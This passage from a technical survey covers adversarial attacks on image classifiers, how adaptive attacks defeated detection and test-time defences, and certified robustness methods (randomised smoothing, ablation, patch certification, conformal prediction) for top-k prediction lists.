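The system is right in two of the six cases, and an attacker can aim for any of the other four. In the first section's example, a photograph of a cat has "dog" as the runner-up and "fox" third. An attacker who ignores the rule puts "dog" first and sets off the alarm, so the system correctly answers "cat". An attacker who knows the rule could put "dog" first without setting off the alarm, or push both "dog" and "fox" above "cat". The attacker could also leave "cat" first and set off the alarm, which makes the system discard a correct answer. The rule therefore creates adversarial inputs that the base model alone would classify correctly.

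### How attackers bypassed the log-odds test

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues is a refined version of this rule. It adds noise to the image and flags it if any class's score rises unusually fast relative to the predicted class's. It outputs the class with the most unusual rise. Their own adaptive attack, PGD averaged over noisy copies of the image, weakened the test but didn't defeat it.

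Tramèr and colleagues found out why that attack hadn't done more damage by splitting the quantity the test measures. For a predicted class $a$, another class $c$ and noise $\eta$, the average gain is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_c(x+\eta) - z_a(x+\eta)\big]}_{\text{lead of } c \text{ on noisy copies}} + \underbrace{z_a(x) - z_c(x)}_{\text{lead of } a \text{ on the image itself}}$$

PGD gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead on the image itself. CW stops near the decision boundary, where noise often changes the prediction. Averaging PGD over noisy copies of the image makes the wrong prediction steadier but leaves its lead abnormally large, so the test can still detect it.

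In the earlier worked example, PGD gave "dog" a lead of 7 over "cat", and noise cut this lead by 3, well above the typical 0.5. Suppose the attacker settles for a smaller lead, with logits of 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", and noise changes these to 4.8 and 2.1. The lead now shrinks by only 0.3, so the system doesn't detect the attack and answers "dog".

To get such ordinary-looking logits, Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

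$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

On CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the attack always fooled the classifier. The original paper had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks in this setting, but the test detected 17% of the attacked images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten. Averaging the new objective over noisy copies reduced detection to 0%, below the false-alarm rate on clean images.

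Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed a similar attack, which they called logit mimicry. It copies the average logits of clean images in the target class and the average logits of their noisy versions. They used a ResNet-56, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
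| CW loss | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| CW loss, averaged over noisy copies | 3.6% | 48.8% |
| Logit mimicry | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The table covers one noise strength. At three others, the test caught 29% to 78% of the noise-averaged attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, but at most 2.2% of the mimicry attacks.

Hosseini and colleagues measured how often the test detected attacks, not how often it restored the correct class. But the test changes the answer only after it detects an attack, so if it detects 0.3% of attacked images, it can correct at most 0.3%. Before the bypass, Roth and colleagues had reported 92.7% accuracy under ordinary PGD, although for a different network and a more elaborate version of the method. With the CW loss, the correct class was the most probable on average within a range of noise strengths, but there was no such range with mimicry.

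Hosseini and colleagues trained a small network to detect mimicry attacks from the logits they produce, and it caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false alarm rate. When the attack also targeted this detector, it caught only 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry attacks but still only 2.9% of those that also targeted it.

Logit matching threatens any selector that uses only the base model's scores, such as the logit corrector of Li and colleagues. These selectors must give the same answer for two images with identical logits. If an attacked photograph of a cat has the same logits as a clean photograph of a dog, the selector can be right about at most one of them. The two photographs also have the same candidate list, so "cat" has the same rank in both.

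The argument doesn't apply to a selector that uses separate evidence, and it is weaker if the attacker can't match the logits closely. Tramèr and colleagues note that this matching is hard on adversarially trained networks, but they leave open how well the log-odds test would work on those networks.

### Why the designers' own tests missed these attacks

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including the log-odds test. They found that designers often tested new defences with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without modifying it to suit the new defence. They suspect this is partly because earlier papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, not how the researchers arrived at it. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' own and needed no new techniques. But no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues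 conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated.

One of the thirteen defenses was a generative classifier that, like the diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues, scores each class separately and uses random samples. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same unaltered image repeatedly, the system misclassified it 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore succeed just by resubmitting the same image. Using more samples would fix this but would require more computation.

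Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer of a network. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version, but a better attack reduced this to 0.16%. Adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the network much less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the evidence for the ideas behind the thirteen defences was inadequate, not that the ideas are worthless.

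### Defences that try to undo the attack

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that adjust the image or the network for each input. They compared each defence with its static model, the same network without the adjustment. All results are for CIFAR-10. The $L_\infty$ limit was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255. The first five defences in the table use an adversarially trained network.

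| Defence | Tries to undo the attack | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Static model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | No | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Anti-adversaries | No | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| HD | Yes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AID-purifier | Yes | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reverse attack | Yes | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Closed-loop control | Yes | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
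| Self-supervised purification | Yes | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Yes | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| ADP | Yes | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

(For closed-loop control, 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues got when they repeated the original test. Its designers had reported 50%.)

Seven of the nine methods try to recover the original class by repairing the image or the network's internal activations. SODEF instead adds a layer meant to keep the network's response stable. The anti-adversary method increases the network's confidence in whichever class ranks first, so it can't restore a class that no longer does. None of the nine rescores a shortlist of the network's top predictions.

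On the five adversarially trained networks, no defence improved on the static model. Four of the five had slightly lower accuracy, but several of these comparisons used only 1,000 images, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. Of the other four defences, ADP gained the most, 33.7 points over an undefended network, but its accuracy was still well below that of the adversarially trained networks in the table.

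HD comes from *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, in which a second attack corrected most of the changed predictions. Before each prediction, HD alters the image to raise the cross-entropy summed over all classes, on the theory that this changes a wrong prediction more easily than a right one. Croce and colleagues tested HD on three adversarially trained networks. Against perturbations made for the networks without HD, adding HD raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points. When the attack took HD into account, the changes were −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points. The second attack's success is therefore weak evidence that it would work against an attacker who plans for it.

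The designers of the reverse attack, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, argued that knowledge of their defence wouldn't help an attacker. The defence alters the image to lower a self-supervised loss $L_s$, which measures how consistently the network represents different crops and recolourings of the same image. Ordinary attacks raise this loss by accident. An attacker who wants to avoid the repair must therefore keep $L_s$ low while raising the classification loss $L_c$, which Mao and colleagues write as maximising

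$$L_c(x', y) - \lambda L_s(x')$$

A larger $\lambda$ hides the attack better but leaves less of the allowed perturbation for causing an error. Mao and colleagues call this a lose-lose situation for the attacker.

The trade-off exists only for an attacker who tries to evade the repair. Croce and colleagues instead attacked the prediction made after the repair, using approximate gradients, and reduced accuracy to 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the static model. They used batches of 50 images instead of the original 512, which may have weakened the defence. But attacks on the static model alone gave almost the same accuracy as in the original paper (63.9% against 63.83%), so the smaller batches probably don't explain the result.

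### High AutoAttack scores for fragile systems

AutoAttack was meant to prevent such overestimates, but it can fail on systems with several stages. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024, *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*) put a small denoising network, the front end, before a classifier. They trained only the front end, for one pass through the data or less, and it barely altered the images. They also built ensembles of three such systems that picked one at random for each prediction.

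| CIFAR-10 ensemble | Clean | AutoAttack | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 96% | 74% | 1% |
| Adversarial training with a limit of 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the most misleading score was 90.8%, for an ensemble whose true robust accuracy is at most 18.2%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the best ensemble of ordinarily trained networks scored 63% under AutoAttack and 0% when the attack bypassed the front end.

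The front end masks gradients, so an attack that follows the gradient through it doesn't find an error. Because the front end hardly changes the image, the attacker can ignore it and use the classifier's own gradient. Square Attack also avoids the masking, because it needs no gradients. It reduced the accuracy of a single ResNet-18 with a front end to 1%, whereas AutoAttack's gradient attacks left it at 75%. Square Attack was much less effective against the ensembles, probably because their scores changed between queries even when the image didn't.

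A top-k selector could have the same problem without any randomness or front end. A small change to an image usually leaves the candidate list unchanged, so the gradient carries no information about how close another class is to entering it. MAARS's count of shared names is just as unhelpful to a gradient attack. Neither step makes the system safe, because an attacker can replace either one with a smooth approximation or directly test the effect of changes to the image.

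AutoAttack can also give misleading results when researchers use it to make images for testing another system. By default, it returns the original image if it can't fool the network it is attacking, so when that network is robust, most of the "attacked" images are unchanged. Croce and colleagues found that SODEF had 60.9% accuracy on images made this way, but 52.2% when every image contained a strong perturbation.

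### What a selector might still offer

A selector that doesn't stop an informed attacker could still make the attack require more computation. Croce and colleagues suggest that extra computation by the defender could force the attacker to do even more, but only as a hope for future work. The log-odds test is a counterexample, because its ten-noise version runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image, while the basic logit-matching attack needed none and went undetected 90% of the time.

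The evidence that a selector can help is better when the attacker can't see inside it. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences, including the log-odds test, against attackers who had no access to the network's parameters. Each attacker labelled training images by querying the defended system, trained a substitute network on those labels, and attacked the substitute. On CIFAR-10, the log-odds test raised accuracy under attack by an average of 19.3 points over an undefended network, and by 31.9 points when the attacker had all the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the average gain was only 2.3 points.

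Part of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from the alarms, because an attacker can't use a flagged image to train the substitute. Mahmood and colleagues also had the system give flagged images a null label instead of a corrected class, so their results support using the test to block attacks but don't show how often it would restore the correct answer.

Even an attacker who sees only the final labels can sometimes defeat a hidden step. Croce and colleagues attacked the anti-adversary method with RayS, which needs only the predicted label, and removed the method's entire apparent advantage with 10,000 queries. Secrecy is most likely to protect a system when attackers can make few queries and can't buy or copy the system to practise on.

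The remaining claim is that a selector could make an adversarially trained network more robust. The evidence against it includes the five results from Croce and colleagues and the comparison in which CIFS gained only 0.3 points when each network was at its most robust. But these methods all repair images or internal features, mostly using networks closely tied to the one under attack, so the results don't rule out a gain from a selector that uses separate evidence. RDC, the diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues, did better than an adversarially trained network in their own adaptive tests, though it scored all the classes rather than a shortlist.

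### Requirements for a fair test

Croce and colleagues recommend several checks for test-time defences, and a top-k selector needs a few more because it can fail in two places. A fair test should include:

- **Attacks on the final answer.** The attack's objective should be highest when the whole system is wrong, not when the base model is wrong.
- **Separate attacks on the list and the selector.** One attack should push the correct class out of the top $k$. Another should keep it in the list while raising a different candidate's score in the selector. An image counts as correct only if the system survives every attack on it.
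- **Attacks on the base model alone.** These can still fool the full system, and the test should keep strong perturbations even when they fail to fool the base model.
- **Attacks that need no gradients.** Square Attack uses the system's scores and RayS uses only its labels, so both can reveal masked gradients.
- **Suitable treatment of hard steps and randomness.** Gradient attacks need smooth approximations for steps such as choosing the top $k$, and averages over many runs if the system is random. The test should also allow the attacker to submit the same image repeatedly.
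- **The same base model without the selector.** It should face its own strongest attack within the same limit. An undefended network is too easy a baseline.
- **Coverage and selector accuracy on the same attacked images.** Without both, nobody can tell whether a failure calls for a longer list or a better selector.
- **Clean accuracy and running time.** Clean accuracy should include the errors caused by false alarms.
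- **Checks that the attacks work.** Accuracy should approach zero as the limit grows, and attacks that take the selector into account should do at least as much damage as attacks that ignore it. In the experiments of Boytsov and colleagues, accuracy under gradient attacks stayed above zero even when the limit allowed any change to any pixel, a clear sign that the attacks were failing.

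## Mathematical guarantees for top-k predictions

The coverage figures so far are upper bounds because each was measured under a particular attack. Proofs can give lower bounds that hold against every attack within the limit, including top-k attacks.

### Randomised smoothing

Most of these proofs rely on randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the original classifier on every copy and counts the answers as votes. It ranks the classes by their share of the votes, not by their logits. The proof applies only to this new classifier.

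Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy of the input the label $i$. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so each $p_i$ also changes only slightly, however erratic the original classifier is. A change of $L_2$ size $r$ can raise $p_i$ to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + r/\sigma)$ and lower it to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

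The correct class $y$ must stay first until its lowest possible share meets the highest possible share of the runner-up $b$. This happens at the certified radius, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived in 2019:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\Big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a correct class with 50% of the votes and a runner-up with 20% have a certified radius of about 0.21.

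### Why k rivals are harder to handle than one

To push the correct class out of the top two, an attacker must make two rival classes overtake it. The obvious way to extend the formula above is to use the second-strongest rival. If two rivals have 20% each, the formula again gives 0.21, as if the second place on the list added no protection.

This is too pessimistic, because each noisy copy casts only one vote, which can't count for both rivals. The rivals start with 40% of the votes between them. At a radius of 0.21 they can have at most 57%, or 28% each if split evenly, while the correct class still has at least 34%. Both rivals can match the correct class only once the radius reaches 0.26, where all three classes have about 30%.

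Jia and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general formula. Take the $k$ strongest rivals, and let $P_t$ be the combined share of the weakest $t$ of them. The top-k radius $R$ is the solution of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big) = \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(P_t) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The lowest share in a group can't exceed the group's average, so if the average is below the correct class's share, at least one rival in the group has a smaller share than the correct class. The formula covers groups of every size because a single rival with a very large share would raise the average of the full group and make the limit looser. With $k=1$, the formula reduces to the top-1 radius. For larger $k$, it has no closed-form solution, and Jia and colleagues solve it by binary search.

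The radius is also provably tight. For any larger change, some classifier with the same vote shares drops the correct class from its top-$k$ list. The proof constructs a classifier in which all $k$ rival classes catch up with the correct class at once. Guaranteeing a larger radius would require information about the classifier beyond its vote shares.

The exact vote shares are unknown in practice, so Jia and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used statistical margins wide enough that the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image.

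### What the certified list leaves for a selector

These are the certified accuracies for an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10:

| Length of list | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 45.2% |
| 2 | n/a | 58.8% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 62.8% | n/a |

On ImageNet, a perfect selector could raise certified accuracy by at most 16.2 points with five candidates and 11.2 points with three. By the same break-even formula, a selector with five candidates improves on the certified top-1 accuracy only if it provably picks the correct class on more than 46.6/62.8, or 74%, of the images whose lists have a certificate.

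The $L_2$ limit of 0.5 is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a standard-size ImageNet photograph, moves each color value by about a third of a brightness step. On CIFAR-10 it moves each value by about 2.3 steps, whereas Yan's attacks allowed eight, so these results don't show how low that network's top-2 coverage could go.

Larger perturbation limits may also reduce the benefit of a top-$k$ list. Jia and colleagues found that the gaps between the certified accuracies for different $k$ narrowed on CIFAR-10 as the radius grew, but stayed about the same on ImageNet.

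### Attacks on a few pixels

Some attackers change only a few pixels, but by large amounts. Changing five colour pixels from one extreme to the other has an $L_2$ size of about 3.9, far beyond the limit above, so a Gaussian proof is of little use. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead used randomised ablation, which keeps a random selection of pixels in each copy and blanks out the rest.

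If a copy keeps $e$ of the image's $d$ pixels and the attacker changes $r$ of them, the chance that the copy contains at least one changed pixel is

$$q = 1 - \binom{d-r}{e} \Big/ \binom{d}{e}$$

An attack can change the votes only of copies that keep at least one altered pixel, and $q$ is the share of such copies. On ImageNet each copy kept 1,000 pixels, so if an attacker alters five pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, $q$ is about 9.6%. At worst, the correct class loses 9.6% of the votes and the other classes together gain 9.6%. To stay first in that case, the correct class needs a lead of more than 19 percentage points. To stay in the top three against three equally strong rivals, it needs a lead of only about 13 points, because the gained votes are split among the rivals.

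| Pixels changed | ImageNet, top 1 | ImageNet, top 3 | CIFAR-10, top 1 | CIFAR-10, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 60.8% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 78.0% |

When converted to a pixel count, the earlier Gaussian certificate guaranteed a top-3 accuracy of only 9.0% on ImageNet with five changed pixels. The new radius is tight for $k=1$, and for larger $k$ no proof of this kind could extend it by more than one pixel. With five changed pixels, a perfect selector choosing from three candidates could raise accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on ImageNet and 14.4 on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from 500 test images.

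### Adversarial patches

A patch attacker can change every pixel inside one region, like someone putting a sticker on a product. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, present a top-k certificate for this case, called CostCert. It uses votes from masked copies:

1. Make 224 copies of the image, each showing only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, with the strip starting at a different column each time.
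2. Classify each copy and count its answer as one vote.
3. For each possible position of the patch, discard the votes from strips that the patch overlaps. The remaining "clean" votes are out of the attacker's reach.
4. Calculate how many extra votes the attacker would need to bring $k$ rivals level with the correct class, and compare this with the number of votes a patch can control.

If $v_y$ is the correct class's clean vote and $v_{(j)}$ is that of the $j$-th strongest rival, the cost in step 4 is

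$$C_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max\big(0,\; v_y - v_{(j)}\big)$$

CostCert guarantees that the correct class stays in the top $k$ if, for every patch position, pushing it out would take more votes than the attacker controls. To be safe, it counts a tie as a loss for the correct class. Because CostCert uses no random sampling, its certificate doesn't have the chance of error that randomized smoothing has.

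In an invented example, 10 of 20 copies vote "cat", 5 vote "dog" and 5 vote "fox", and a patch can overlap three strips. In the worst case, all three are cat strips, which leaves clean votes of 7, 5 and 5. The attacker can give two of the three votes to "dog" and tie it with "cat", so "cat" has no top-1 certificate. To remove "cat" from the top two, the attacker must also tie "fox" with "cat". This would take four votes in total, and only three are available, so "cat" has a top-2 certificate.

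Earlier methods, including PatchGuard, compared the correct class with one rival at a time. In the example, either "dog" or "fox" could reach 8 if it received all three of the attacker's votes. Pairwise comparison therefore counts both as able to overtake "cat", even though that would take six votes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the comparison in effect multiplies the attacker's votes by 999.

The error in pairwise comparison is largest for big patches. Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 ImageNet images for which all 224 strips voted for the correct class. A patch 96 pixels wide can control 114 of those votes, leaving the correct class with 110. The attacker could give all 114 to any one of the 999 other classes, so pairwise comparison can't rule any of them out and certifies only that the correct class is in the top 1,000. Bringing two classes level with the correct one would take 220 votes,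 more than the patch controls, so CostCert certifies that the correct class is in the top two for all 2,365 images.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. Both methods use the same votes, so only the proof differs.

| Length of list | Clean accuracy | Pairwise comparison | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
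| 3 | 84.2% | 49.8% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 52.1% | 66.4% |

Under pairwise comparison, the older proof, a selector that chooses among five candidates instead of taking the first can raise certified accuracy by at most 11.1 percentage points. Under CostCert, the limit is 25.4 points. For patches 96 pixels wide, certified accuracy was zero with pairwise comparison and between 29.9% and 57.3% with CostCert, depending on the dataset and on whether the list had five or ten candidates.

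A selector could add somewhat less than the 25.4 points to the best available system. PatchGuard's full version, which also masks suspicious strips, had a certified top-1 accuracy of 43.5% at the same patch size. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that newer masking methods certify the first choice better than voting does, although those methods don't extend easily to longer lists. CostCert's experiments also assume a single square patch.

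### Prediction sets of varying length

A top-k certificate fixes the length of the list and measures its coverage, whereas conformal prediction lets the user choose the coverage and varies the length with the input. The method needs a score for how well each label fits an input, such as its softmax probability, and a calibration set of labelled examples that the model didn't train on. For 90% coverage, it finds the threshold that the correct label's score reaches on about 90% of the calibration examples. For a new input, it returns every label whose score reaches the threshold.

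The clean cat photograph from the first section has probabilities of 68%, 31% and 1%, so a threshold of 20% gives the set "cat, dog". An image with a 95% probability for one class gets a single label. The guarantee holds for any model, but the sets must be longer if the model is inaccurate.

Conformal prediction assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, which an attack breaks. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with demonstrating this failure in 2022 for $L_2$ attacks. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes their remedy, which smooths the score over copies of the input with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A change of size $\epsilon$ to the input then moves the score by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$, and the method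 relaxes the threshold by that amount.

The cost of this protection is longer sets. One version of the calculation comes from Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*. To guarantee coverage of $1-\alpha$ within radius $r$, the sets must first have coverage of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

on noisy copies of unattacked inputs. With $\sigma = 0.5$, guaranteeing 90% at a radius of 0.25 requires about 96.3%, and at a radius of 0.5 it requires 98.9%. Covering those last few per cent means including labels that the model considers unlikely.

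#### How long the sets are

Gendler and colleagues' method ignored the error from using a limited number of noisy copies. Correcting for this error often produced trivial sets that list every label, according to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), and such sets are useless to a selector. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) obtained shorter sets with tighter bounds on the smoothed score, but the sets grew quickly with fewer than 2,000 copies. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the requirement to about 150 copies on CIFAR-10 by recording only whether each copy's score passes a threshold.

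The single-sample method, RCP1, uses one noisy copy and certifies the coverage of the whole procedure rather than each score. On ImageNet, its sets were about as large as those from the 150-copy method when run with 64 to 128 copies. RCP1 took 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images with a large model, compared with 71 minutes for 128 copies.

Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that average set size can be misleading. If half of the sets contain one label and the other half contain all 1,000, the average is about 500. A method that always returns 100 labels has a lower average but is never useful. They therefore also measure how many sets have fewer than five labels, which is more relevant to a selector than the average.

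Exact sizes are available for a related task, marking every part of a street photograph that might show a certain object while missing no more than 15% of the object on average. Cars filled 5.4% of the picture, and the marked area grew from 8.3% without protection to 11.0% with protection at a radius of 0.06. Pedestrians filled 1.6%, and the marked area grew from 18.9% to 25.2%. In both cases, protection at a very small radius made the marked area about a third larger.

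#### Limits of the guarantee

Conformal coverage is an average over inputs, so a 90% guarantee allows the method to fail every time on some rare type of image, as long as the overall rate holds. RCP1's guarantee also averages over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the prediction set, so an attack could leave the correct label in the set but add dozens of wrong ones.

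*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) calculates the score only from features of network traffic that the attacker can't change. The attack therefore doesn't change the score, and there is no need to bound its effect. A selector with access to such features would only need to be accurate. Photographs rarely have them, because an attacker can usually alter any pixel.

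### From a certified list to a certified answer

All of these proofs guarantee that the correct answer stays in the list, but they don't identify which candidate it is. Guaranteeing recovery also requires a proof that the selector ranks the correct class above every other class that could enter the list, on every image within the limit. Proving that the selector picks correctly from the clean image's list is not enough, because the attacker can change the other candidates. For example, "cat" might appear with "dog" and "fox" under one attack and with "wolf" and "lynx" under another.

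If the selector's proof covers all the classes, the selector is already a certified classifier, and the list adds nothing to the guarantee. The list helps only if it provably excludes the classes that could beat "cat" in the selector. One way to prove that they are excluded is to certify all $k$ places on the list. If $k$ particular classes provably stay in the top $k$, no other class can enter.

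A simpler approach is to smooth the whole system. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explicitly allows for a pipeline of several models. Each noisy copy of the image would pass through both the base model and the selector, and the vote would be taken over the final answers. The ordinary top-1 radius then applies to the system. However, the selector has to work well on noisy images and run on every copy.

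Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 runs per image to reach a certified accuracy of 56.08% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. A diffusion classifier that takes 1.43 seconds per run would need about 48 minutes per image to do the same. Their own method replaces most of the runs with a quick check. They tune it on unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs pass with a prediction that an attack has changed. This lowers the total to 51 runs per image, but only 56% of images pass the check, compared with 70% for the full certificate, and the guarantee no longer holds for each individual image.

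A better single classifier may be more accurate than a selector that chooses from a certified top-k list. The certified diffusion classifier described earlier had a top-1 accuracy of 70.7% on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ limit of 0.5. A perfect selector choosing from Jia and colleagues' certified top three would reach 67.2% at the same limit, although a list from a newer base model would probably include the correct class more often.
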